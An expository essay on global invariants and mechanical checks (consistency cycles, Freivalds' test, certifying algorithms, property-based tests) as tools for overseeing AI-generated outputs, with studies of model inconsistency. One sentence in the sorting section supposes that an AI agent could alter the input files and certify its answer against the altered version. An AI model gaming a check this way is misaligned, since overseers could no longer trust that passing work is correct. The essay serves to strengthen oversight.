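# Cheaply checkable global invariants as a tool for overseeing AI outputs

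## What a global invariant is

AI systems write programs, proofs, plans and reports that run to thousands of lines, often in fields their users barely know. The overseer is the person or AI system that accepts each result, sends it back, or decides whether to reward the model for it. An overseer who cannot judge the whole result reads parts of it instead, and the parts usually read well. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) says this training "rewards local coherence, not logical entailment".

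An output is locally plausible if a competent reader who looks at one part at a time would accept every part. It can still be wrong as a whole. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the example of a system that compiles an incident report from dozens of retrieved passages. Every statement in the report has a source, but the sources contain conflicting dates or give different causes for the same event, so the report contains an error whatever actually happened. Closer reading may not reveal such errors. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research from the early 1990s in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the contradictory passages were far apart.

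An invariant is a condition that every correct output must satisfy. For example, a school timetable must never put one teacher in two rooms at the same hour. Anyone who finds such a clash knows the timetable contains an error, without having to judge whether the timetable is good overall. This invariant is global because it relates distant parts of the output, so no single part shows the violation. Each class's page looks normal, and the clash appears only when someone compares the pages. A mechanical check is a fixed procedure that a machine runs to determine whether an invariant holds. For the timetable, it sorts all lessons by teacher and hour and looks for duplicates.

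Such a check can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a faulty output that passes, and a false alarm is a correct output that the check rejects. Let *C* be the set of correct outputs and *I* the set of outputs that satisfy the invariant. By definition, every correct output satisfies the invariant, so *C* lies inside *I*, and the misses are the outputs in *I* but not in *C*. There may be a great many misses. For example, a timetable without clashes can still leave out mathematics. False alarms cannot occur as long as the condition really is an invariant and the machine reads the output correctly. If one does occur, either correct outputs can break the condition or the machine has misread something. An overseer can safely add more invariants, because each one may remove misses and can never exclude a correct output.

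Programmers use "invariant" more narrowly. A loop invariant is a condition that holds when a repeated block of instructions begins and that every pass through the block preserves. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger with their difference. Starting from 48 and 36, it gives 12 and 36, then 12 and 24, then 12 and 12. The numbers change, but their greatest common divisor is 12 at every step, which is why the method ends on the right answer. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) traces this use of invariants to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. A loop invariant applies to the successive states of a running program, but an overseer often has only the finished product. The wider sense of "invariant" covers conditions on that product, whether or not a program made it.

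### Claims that cannot all be true

Suppose a purchasing report contains three statements, many pages apart: A is cheaper than B, B is cheaper than C, and C is cheaper than A. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the prices. From *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* it follows that *a* < *c*, which contradicts *c* < *a*. No prices whatever make the three statements true together. Yet a reader who sees only two of them has nothing to object to, because for each pair there are prices that fit:

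| Claims the reader sees | Prices that make both true |
|---|---|
| A cheaper than B, B cheaper than C | A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 |
| B cheaper than C, C cheaper than A | B = 1, C = 2, A = 3 |
| C cheaper than A, A cheaper than B | C = 1, A = 2, B = 3 |

This can happen even when the reader is careful. An expert with unlimited time who is shown any two of the claims should conclude that they don't conflict.

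Logicians call such a group a minimal unsatisfiable subset. He and colleagues define it as an inconsistent set of claims whose proper subsets are all consistent. A long report with a global inconsistency is rarely minimal itself, but it contains a minimal set among hundreds of harmless statements. Whether an overseer can see the conflict depends on how many claims they consider together. An overseer who compares claims two at a time will miss every conflict that requires three, and one who reads a page at a time will miss even a plain contradiction between a sentence on page 4 and another on page 90.

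The mechanical check for the price example is simple. Draw an arrow from the cheaper product to the dearer one for every comparison in the report, and search for a path that returns to its starting point. Any such cycle proves that at least one comparison is false, and the time the search takes grows only in proportion to the number of products and arrows. The machine needs no price list. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, applied this method to language models: they asked each model to compare pairs of historical dates or places, turned the answers into arrows, and estimated what share of the arrows would have to go before no cycle remained. None of their 12 models was free of cycles throughout. For GPT-4o the share ranged from about 1% to 14% on three sets of dates, and for some small models it went above 80% on American geography.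 All of these models are old by now, and the lasting part of the study is the method. (Computing the exact minimum number of arrows to remove is a hard problem, which is why the scores are estimates. Finding out whether there is a cycle at all is easy.)

*Macaw*, an early question-answering model, gave inconsistent answers about sparrows. It answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats this example from earlier work. A related test checks whether a forecaster's probabilities for connected events are consistent with one another.

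Comparing every pair of claims takes 435 comparisons for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100, and He and colleagues prove that it still cannot detect every inconsistency. For any *N* of at least 3, they construct *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims that are consistent in pairs but inconsistent together. The construction is essentially a colouring problem, which a seating plan can illustrate. Four guests sit at three tables, and for each of the six pairs of guests there is a claim that the two sit at different tables. The six claims cannot all be true, because at least two guests must share a table. Any five can be true together, because the two guests in the omitted claim can share a table.

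A conflict can involve far more claims than that. A ring of a hundred switches, each up or down, might be described by a hundred claims, one for each pair of neighbours, that the two are in the "same" or "opposite" positions. Going around the ring must lead back to the first switch's position, so the number of "opposite" claims must be even. If it is odd, no arrangement of switches satisfies all hundred claims, but removing any one claim makes the other ninety-nine satisfiable. In the notation of He and colleagues, the claims are *z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ ⊕ *x*ᵢ for *i* from 1 to *N*, together with *z*_N+1 = *z*₁, where each *z* and *x* is 0 or 1 and ⊕ is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. The claims are consistent exactly when *x*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*_N = 0. Checking ninety-nine of the hundred claims therefore reveals nothing about whether all of them can be true together. A machine can settle that in one pass by counting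 the "opposite" claims. Few real documents are this extreme, but the example shows how much less work checking can take than reading.

This pattern was known before language models and also occurs outside text. The Penrose tribar is a drawing of a triangle made of three solid beams, in which each corner looks buildable but the whole figure is impossible. Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, uses it to introduce a general definition. A family of partial descriptions is locally consistent if any two of them agree about whatever they both describe. It is globally consistent if all of them can be recovered from a single description of everything. The price claims are also locally consistent. "A is cheaper than B" and "B is cheaper than C" share only product B, so they cannot conflict. Abramsky's subject is quantum mechanics, where measurements produce data with this pattern. In mathematics, Terence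 Tao distinguishes between local and global errors in proofs.

### What an invariant is not

Several other kinds of check resemble an invariant but support different conclusions. For example, a program might have to find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36.

| Kind of check | In this case | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Worked test case | Someone has already worked out that the answer is 12 | The program is right on this input |
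| Invariant | The answer must divide both 48 and 36 | This condition reveals no error; 4 and 6 also pass |
| Full specification | The answer divides both, and no larger number does | The answer is correct |
| Certificate | The program supplies 12 along with 12 = 48 − 36 | The answer is correct, after a little arithmetic |
| Judge's opinion | A model reads the answer and rates it | The model found it convincing |

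Unlike a worked test case, an invariant does not require anybody to know the right answer in advance, so an overseer can apply it to numbers with a thousand digits or to a question nobody has answered before. However, some wrong answers, such as 6, also satisfy the invariant.

A specification is a precise statement of what an output must do or contain, and a full one rules out every wrong answer. It is therefore much stronger than an invariant and usually much harder to write. No machine-testable specification exists for "a sound plan for the merger", but someone can write down the invariant "the plan never spends more cash than the company has" in a minute. Even a full specification does not protect the overseer against the specification gap, which is the difference between the statement the machine checked and what the overseer wanted.

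A certificate is extra material that comes with an answer and makes it easy to verify. For example, the equation 48 − 36 = 12 can certify that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36. Any number that divides both 48 and 36 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can exceed 12, and 12 divides both. An overseer can check this with one subtraction and two divisions instead of searching through all larger candidates. The producer of the answer has to supply a certificate, whereas an overseer can test an invariant without the producer's help.

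A judge model's opinion is the easiest of the five to obtain, and it covers qualities that no invariant captures, such as whether an argument persuades. But neither its approval nor its rejection of an output is proof, and its verdicts can contradict one another. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four fairly small and now dated models compare summaries of 30 documents. Eight systems had summarised each document, and the judge picked the better summary from every pair. If "better" means higher on some scale of quality, a judge that prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A has made at least one mistake. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples formed such a cycle, depending on the judge. Each document has 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On fluency, the figure for one judge reached two thirds. Cycles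 arise easily when summaries are nearly equal in quality, so a few of them do not discredit a judge. They show, however, that an invariant can apply to a judge's verdicts even where none is available for the summaries themselves.

Showing a judge everything at once doesn't reliably solve the problem either. He et al. gave models sets of roughly 30 claims with planted contradictions and asked for the largest subset that could all be true together. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98% of the valid claims when they came from one fact-checking dataset, but 57% when they came from another, in which true and false versions differed by small factual edits.

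### Measuring the difference between local and global

*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much an overseer loses by checking part by part. TODs are task-oriented dialogues, in which a system helps a user find or book something. In one of the paper's examples, the database holds two Spanish restaurants and a Lebanese one called Beirut. The user asks for Spanish food, then specifies a cheap Spanish restaurant, and the system recommends Beirut, which is "cheap" and Lebanese. The reply reads well and agrees with the database, and it is wrong only because the user asked for Spanish food.

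Labruna and colleagues treat every such detail in a dialogue (a cuisine, a district, a price range, a number of matches) as a variable, and impose six types of constraint. A value must suit its place in the sentence, which rules out phrases like "a restaurant in the expensive". Mentions of the same thing in different turns must agree, and alternatives listed in one utterance must differ. The other three types require that if the dialogue implies no match, at least one match, or exactly *n* matches, the same is true in the database. A constraint solver, a general-purpose program for problems of this form, then computes which combinations of values the constraints permit, and the dialogue passes if its own combination is among them.

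The test set held 108 dialogue-database pairs. Half were consistent, and in the other half the researchers had randomly changed values to create a conflict. With constraints over the whole dialogue, the check classified 91.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when the check examined each turn separately and rejected a dialogue if any turn failed. Both versions used the same human annotations, so the drop of more than twelve points comes from examining turns separately.

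Those annotations matter a good deal. When GPT-4o extracted the values from the text instead, the global check reached only 75.9%, so mistakes in reading the dialogue reduced accuracy more than the restriction to single turns had. The 91.6% is probably also slightly too high. About a tenth of the original dialogues were already inconsistent, and the researchers used the same solver to remove them, so it was later tested on consistent dialogues that it had helped select. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as Labruna and colleagues acknowledge. And a single accuracy figure combines misses with false alarms, which an overseer would want to know separately.

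A second measurement, *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026), tests the models that produce the answers. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-3 70B on 621 yes-or-no questions about 30 dynamical systems, which are mathematical models of things that change over time. The questions concern eleven properties, such as being chaotic, random or periodic, and thirteen rules connect these properties. For instance, a chaotic system is deterministic and therefore not random. Some questions form dialogues of three to six turns, and a dialogue counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. When asked for a direct answer, the models got 91.6% to 94.0% of individual questions right but only 67.3% to 75.5% of dialogues. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, its scores fell to 88.2% on individual questions and 53.1% on dialogues.

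Independent errors could explain this result, which Thomas takes as a sign that the models cannot hold on to a consistent picture of a system. By his own arithmetic, a model that is right 92% of the time, with independent errors, gets through three turns without a mistake with probability 0.92³ ≈ 0.78 and through six with probability 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61, which is about what he observed. He adds that the errors tend to cluster, but clustering would leave more dialogues free of error. The sample is also small. The published percentages fit a total of 49 dialogues, which would put the best and worst direct-answer scores four dialogues apart. Even independent errors are a serious problem for an overseer. Someone who samples single answers finds more than nine in ten correct, while a quarter or more of the complete dialogues contain a mistake.

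One of the thirteen rules can also cause a false alarm. Under this rule, every system with a strange attractor is chaotic. A strange attractor is a fractal pattern on which the motion settles, and some exist without chaos, so a checker with this rule would reject a correct description of such a system. The larger second edition, *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026), has 165 systems, 27 properties and 78 rules, but does not list this one.

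The second edition tests how much models' answers improve when they are made to satisfy every rule. Thomas took the models' answers to simple questions about single properties and used a solver to make the fewest changes needed to satisfy all the rules. He scored the results on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score of LLaMA 3.1-8B, a weak model, rose from 0.22 to 0.33. The score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model to complete the full benchmark, fell by 0.006 from 0.62. Many of Sonnet's repaired answers were still wrong, even though they broke none of the 78 rules.

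## When checking costs less than producing

Overseeing outputs with a mechanical check takes three kinds of work. Someone has to state the invariant precisely enough for a machine to test it, the machine has to run the check, and someone has to investigate each alarm to find out whether the output is really wrong. For the school timetable, all three are easy. The rule about teachers takes one sentence to state, the machine only has to sort the lessons, and a false alarm (two teachers called Smith, say) takes a minute to clear up. Other checks are easy to run but very hard to state, or raise alarms that each take an expert an afternoon to investigate. People who say that checking is easier than producing are usually thinking only of the work of running the check.

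Casting out nines, an old check on multiplication, is easy in all three ways. The checker adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains. In 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652, the factors reduce to 1 and 8, so the product should reduce to 1 × 8 = 8, and it does. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the method to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. The method works because a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by nine. The check is quick because it ignores everything else about the numbers, but it misses every error that is a multiple of nine, such as swapping two digits and writing 7,006,562.

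A fast check that catches every error is harder to get. McConnell and colleagues give a short argument that no checker can verify a bare yes or no faster than a program can compute it. If such a checker existed, anyone could solve the problem just as fast by giving it the answer "yes" and seeing whether it accepts. A fast check must therefore either miss some errors, as casting out nines does, or use more than a bare answer, such as an output detailed enough to test directly or a certificate supplied by the producer.

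### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, combines every row of *A* with every column of *B*. The product has *n*² entries, and each entry takes *n* multiplications, so the method takes *n*³ multiplications in all. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a claimed product *C* without computing *AB*.

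The checker tosses a coin *n* times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones. It computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *Cr*. If *C* = *AB*, the two columns agree for every *r*, because *A*(*Br*) = (*AB*)*r*. So if they differ, *C* is wrong. Because the checker computes *Br* first, it never has to multiply one matrix by another. It only multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about *n*² steps each time.

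Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but suppose a program returns *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. For *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8), and *A*(*Br*) is (1·6 + 2·8, 3·6 + 4·8) = (22, 50). *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test has found the error. There are four possible columns *r*, and two of them reveal it:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
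|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | miss |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | miss |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

For every wrong *C*, the chance that one round misses it is at most 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The *i*th number in *Dr* is then *d*·*r*ⱼ plus a sum that doesn't depend on *r*ⱼ. Suppose every coin except the *j*th has been tossed, so that this sum is fixed. The last coin determines whether *d* is added, and since *d* is not zero, at most one of its two outcomes can make the total zero, as a miss requires. The chance that *k* independent rounds all miss a wrong product is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test need about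 60 million steps and miss a wrong product less than one time in a million.

The test never rejects a correct *C* as long as the arithmetic is exact. With rounded decimals, *Cr* can differ slightly from *A*(*Br*) even when *C* is correct, so the checker has to allow a margin, and errors smaller than the margin will pass. The producer must also be unable to predict *r*. If *r* were known in advance to be (1, 0), the producer could put anything in the second column of *C* and still pass.

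For decades nobody knew how much work Freivalds' test could save, because mathematicians kept finding multiplication methods faster than the schoolbook one. A long-standing conjecture held that computers could in principle multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries, which would have left the test with almost no advantage on very large matrices. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that multiplies matrices in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* to the power 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a partly machine-checked proof that no method has a smaller exponent, which Maier (2026) discusses in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the proof holds, even the fastest method takes more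 steps than checking by a factor that grows roughly as the fourth root of *n*, which is 10 for *n* = 10,000, leaving constants aside. The methods that computers use in practice take closer to *n*³ steps, so the practical saving is larger.

### Checkers that question the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests in the late 1980s. Their program checker examines one answer from an untrusted program and may run the program on further inputs. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, the checker must accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and must reject a wrong answer with very high probability. If the answer is right but the program errs on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject, as McConnell and colleagues note. A rejection therefore proves that the program has a fault, but the checked answer may still be right.

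One of Blum and Kannan's examples is graph isomorphism, the question of whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose a program answers that they are different. The checker can test this answer without having its own method for comparing networks. It secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles the names, and asks the program whether the shuffled copy matches the first network. A correct program answers yes exactly when the coin picked the first. But if the original answer was wrong, the two networks are the same, and the shuffled copy could equally have come from either. The program can then only guess, so each round exposes the error with probability 1/2.

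### Answers that come with certificates

A program checker works with unmodified programs. A certifying algorithm, as McConnell and colleagues define it, does part of the checker's work by returning a certificate *w* along with its answer *y* for an input *x*. A separate, simple program then tests whether *w* proves that *y* is right for *x*.

Suppose a club wants to split into two teams so that no two rivals play on the same side. If each member is a point and each rivalry is a line, the task is to two-colour a graph so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If a split exists, the two team lists certify it, and the checker only has to confirm that each line joins members of different teams. If no split exists, the certificate is an odd cycle. For example, five members might form a ring in which each is a rival of the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which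 would put the fifth member on the same team as the first, even though they are rivals. The checker confirms that the lines are in the graph, form a ring and are odd in number.

Finding either certificate takes little extra work. The program colours one member red, that member's rivals green, their rivals red, and so on through the club. If it finds two rivals with the same colour, it traces both back along the lines that gave them their colours. These paths, together with the line joining the two rivals, contain the odd cycle. An overseer only needs to see that an odd cycle rules out a split, and doesn't need to know the theorem that an odd cycle exists whenever a split does not.

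Sorting shows how easily someone can leave out half of a check. A sorted list must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input. A checker that tests only the order will accept 1, 2, 2 as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2, which McConnell and colleagues call a common pitfall. Testing the order takes one pass through the list. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck say that testing whether the items are the same is essentially as hard as sorting, unless the program helps. They propose that the program supply a certificate listing where each item came from in the input. If the input is 30, 10, 20 and the output is 10, 20, 30, the certificate is 2, 3, 1. The checker looks up each position, confirms that the number there matches and ticks the position off. If a position comes up twice, there is a fault. This also takes one pass, and the same checker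 works for every sorting program because it depends only on the definition of sorting.

The checker has to use its own copy of the input. Otherwise a faulty program, or an AI agent with access to the files, could alter the original list and then certify its answer against the altered version.

Certificates also reduce the amount of code that an overseer has to trust. The developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, adopted certificates after finding a bug in one of its modules. LEDA's program for finding the best way to pair up the points of a network has 280 lines, while its checker has 26. The program for testing planarity, which means that a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, has 900 lines, and its two checkers have 130 in total. Producing the certificate can slow a program down, though. McConnell and colleagues put the slowdown for planarity at a factor of two to ten.

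### Reading only a few places in a proof

A certificate may be very long, and a computer can take a long time just to compile a very large formal proof. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that a checker can in principle read only a tiny part of the certificate. The theorem covers every statement with a proof that a machine can verify step by step in a reasonable time. The producer rewrites this proof in a special, longer form, and the checker reads only a few randomly chosen places in it. The number of places stays the same however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a true statement if the producer has rewritten the proof correctly, and it rejects a false statement at least half the time, whatever the producer has written. Repeating the test reduces the chance of accepting a false statement, as in Freivalds' test.

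In an ordinary proof, a single false step can support a false conclusion, and a reader who samples 10 lines out of 10,000 has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The special form spreads the proof's content so widely that any attempt to prove a false statement breaks the rules in a large share of places. The producer has to rewrite the proof in this form and commit to the entire text before the checker chooses where to look. The statement also has to be formal, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover an overseer who spot-checks a report in English.

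*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) applies a related idea to computations. It shows that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, given either a random oracle (a perfectly random function that everyone can consult) or a new assumption about which problems are hard. Certificates for false results may exist, but finding one would take more computing power than anybody has. Namjoshi and Zuck mention more recent certificates, such as SNARKs and STARKs, for companies that offer an algorithm as a service and want to keep parts of it secret. A customer can use one to confirm that the company ran the program it promised, but not that the program was a good one to run.

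### Where the rule fails

The belief that verifying is easier than producing is often based on the P versus NP problem. As The News International explains in *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), this is the question of whether there is a fast way to find solutions to every problem that has a fast way to check them. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but the problem was still open in late November 2026. Even a proof that the answer is no would be little help to an overseer, because the problem concerns only tasks whose solutions are easy to recognise. It gives no reason to think that a good merger plan or a sound diagnosis is easy to recognise.

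Some yes-or-no questions have a short certificate for one answer but may not have one for the other. If a model produces a delivery plan that serves every customer with nine vans, a checker can go through the plan stop by stop. If the model says that eight vans cannot do it, there may be no comparably short certificate to check. The standard example is whether any true-or-false values make a logical formula true. A program can prove that such values exist by listing them. Many programs can also give a step-by-step proof that none exist, but Namjoshi and Zuck point out that nobody can guarantee a proof of manageable length. McConnell and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no problem with short, quickly checkable certificates for both answers belongs to a class called NP ∩ coNP. Most researchers believe that many important problems, including the one about formulas, lie outside that class.

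A short certificate can also take longer to find than the answer. Fast programs can determine, in time proportional to a network's size, whether it would stay connected after losing any two of its points. When McConnell and colleagues wrote, the best program that also produced a certificate took time that grew with the square of the number of points. They still saw uses for slow certifying programs, on small networks and for producing test cases for the fast programs.

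When nobody has yet worked out what to test, most of the effort goes into stating the check. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, designing a checker is "only as difficult as designing an algorithm" for the same problem. That is easier than proving the whole program correct, but it still takes real work. Namjoshi and Zuck compare the two approaches for a compiler, the software that turns source code into a form a machine can run. Proving a 1,000-line part of one correct took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a year of an expert's time. Making the same kind of transformation produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three weeks. The full proof covers every future run, whereas a certificate covers only the run that produced it. A check can also be reused, so one that takes a lot of work to state can be worthwhile for a thousand timetables but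 not for one. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how certification could work at all for tasks with an imprecise or incomplete specification.

A further question is whether a language model checks answers better than it produces them. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave models a random or trivial answer, such as "1" for every mathematics problem, and asked them to check it before solving the problem. Average scores rose across models of various sizes, though ordinary models wrote 20% to 50% more text. Scores rose much further when the suggested answer happened to be correct, even though the models were not told so. These results are more informative than one reason the paper gives for assuming that models check better than they produce, which is that most people think P and NP differ and models' answers tend to match majority opinion. That reason is weak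 because a model can repeat this opinion without being able to check anything.

Wu and Yao take this as a sign that verifying is easier than generating. But a model might do better by adopting the answer it is given, and they acknowledge that a true answer carries extra information. Although checking can help on average, they also found a fair number of questions that models, especially small ones, answered correctly without the checking step and wrongly with it.

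### Telling real faults from false alarms

When faults are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for most of the work of checking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a check catches all 10 but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. About 50 of its 60 alarms are then false. A true invariant holds for every correct output, so it raises no false alarms as long as the machine reads the output correctly, which was the main difficulty in the dialogue study by Labruna and colleagues. Property-based tests and models that look for bugs don't guarantee an absence of false alarms.

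*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for models that find and fix bugs in software, defends models that propose many candidates, arguing that someone can rank or filter the wrong ones later. The instructions in *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs models find with those that maintainers fix, show what this filtering involves. To confirm a single report with high confidence, the reviewer must read every place in the code that could plausibly trigger or block the problem, cite a file and line for each step of the argument, and try to prove the verdict wrong. To dismiss a report because the faulty code can never run, the reviewer must search the entire repository and list the results, or quote the line that prevents it from running. Filtering takes much less work where a mechanical check can replace this review. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a program prover determined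 whether each proposed fix met the stated specification. The paper warns that suggestions from the model it used, the now dated GPT-4o mini, could look entirely reasonable and still send programmers in a fruitless direction.

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested what happens when nobody filters. The researchers took 20 competitive programming problems with 40 submitted programs each, some correct and some not, and asked a model to find and fix bugs. They then repeatedly gave it the edited program with the same request and no record of earlier edits. The models could answer that there were no bugs, but they consistently claimed to find some in correct programs.

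When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one bug at a time, with randomness switched off, it broke a correct program in 29% of steps and repaired an incorrect one in 6%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 42% and 4%. If Flash-Lite's rates stayed constant, the share of correct programs would settle at 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%, regardless of how many were correct at the start. Rewriting the whole file did less damage, and when Flash-Lite rewrote programs that started out faulty, it repaired programs more often (10%) than it broke them (7%). Some runs never settled. In one, the model changed a length from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, then changed it back in the next round, and gave a reason each time.

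Both models are small and old, and current ones may well behave better. Wang-Lin and colleagues also counted a program as correct if it passed all its hidden tests, about 23 on average, so a few of the bugs that seemed invented may have been real. Even so, the edits made programs fail tests they had passed before, and rerunning those tests after every edit would have caught the damage.

Repeating Freivalds' test twenty times makes it very unlikely to miss a wrong product and never causes a false alarm, because a correct product passes every round. But a reviewer with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each independent round has a 64% chance of raising at least one over twenty rounds. Making the reviewer less inclined to report errors doesn't solve this by itself. When Wang-Lin and colleagues suppressed a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracked its belief that a program had a bug, the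 model left every correct program intact but repaired none of the faulty ones.

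## Code: properties that must hold on every run

An overseer can run a program, unlike most other outputs. Most programmers rely on worked test cases, which cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who forgets an unusual case when writing the tests probably forgot it when writing the program too. A machine can test an invariant on any input, including those nobody thought of. Programmers usually call such an invariant a property, and it must hold on every run.

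### Four kinds of property

Many functions come in pairs that undo each other, such as compressing and decompressing a file, or saving and loading a document. Going through both should restore the original, which gives a round-trip property:

```
assert decompress(compress(data)) == data
```

An assertion like this stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Round trips often reveal faults that don't show in any single output. For example, the function `slice_dictionary`, in a library for Amazon's cloud service, splits a table of named values into chunks, but a bug made it return the first chunk repeatedly. If the table holds a, b, c and d and each chunk has room for two, every chunk contains a and b. Each chunk looks normal, but putting them back together loses c and d.

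Compressing data and then decompressing it must return the original data. Decompressing a file and then compressing it again may correctly give a different file, because several compressed files can represent the same data. A compressor that returns its input unchanged also passes the round-trip test, even though it compresses nothing.

Other programs move quantities around without creating or destroying them, so a total must stay the same. This function transfers money between accounts:

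```
def transfer(balances, a, b, amount):
    new_a = balances[a] - amount
    new_b = balances[b] + amount
    balances[a] = new_a
    balances[b] = new_b
```

A function that transfers money between accounts can look correct line by line, and work for any two different accounts, but fail when someone transfers money from an account to itself. Suppose the balance is 100 and the transfer is 30. The function computes 70 and 130, writes 70, and then overwrites it with 130. The sum of all balances has risen by 30, so comparing the sum before and after reveals the fault. The comparison misses a transfer that goes to the wrong account or never happens. If the bank charges fees, the sum has to include the account that receives them, or correct transfers will raise false alarms. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) gives an example from physics, a simulation that should always conserve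 momentum.

A metamorphic relation compares two runs of the same program. It says how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a particular way. Suppose a route planner computes the shortest distance between two points on a map with ten million junctions. Nobody can work out the right answer by hand. But if all roads are two-way, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and building a new road can never make the shortest route longer:

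```
assert distance(roads, a, b) == distance(roads, b, a)
assert distance(roads + [new_road], a, b) <= distance(roads, a, b)
```

If either condition fails, at least one of the two distances is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. A planner that always answers 0 satisfies both conditions, so other properties are needed to catch it. Some relations from school mathematics fail on computers. Most programming languages give 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), because they round after each step. A test that required exact equality would raise a false alarm on a correct program.

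Finally, a fast program can be compared with a slower one that does the same job. The slow version is often only a few lines long and much easier to get right:

```
assert fast_sort(items) == slow_sort(items)
```

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, calls comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms. One of the bugs in that post was in a library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else a single b". In the text "zabb", an older version of the library returned "b" as the first match, although the whole of "zabb" matches and starts earlier. A simple, slow matcher that tries every starting position in turn would return "zabb", and the disagreement would reveal the bug. If the slow program is right, the comparison misses nothing on the inputs it covers. If one model wrote both programs,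 though, they may share a misunderstanding and agree on a wrong answer.

Sometimes the existing program is the standard of correctness. Python has a manual but no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy CPython's functions line by line into the proof assistant Lean. The agents tested every copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. These tests find mistakes in the copies but not in CPython, because a faithful copy reproduces CPython's bugs. The proofs exposed those bugs, because proving something about a function requires working out exactly what it does in every case. By November 2026 the project had covered about 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe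 ordinary Python code that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

### Rules for every program and rules for one

All the properties above depend on what a program is for, but others apply to any program. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls these universal properties and gives type safety, memory safety and the absence of data races as examples. A memory-safe program reads and writes only memory that it is currently allowed to use. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same piece of memory at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing controls the order. Hellerstein calls rules specific to one program "arbitrary", such as "every voter can only vote once".

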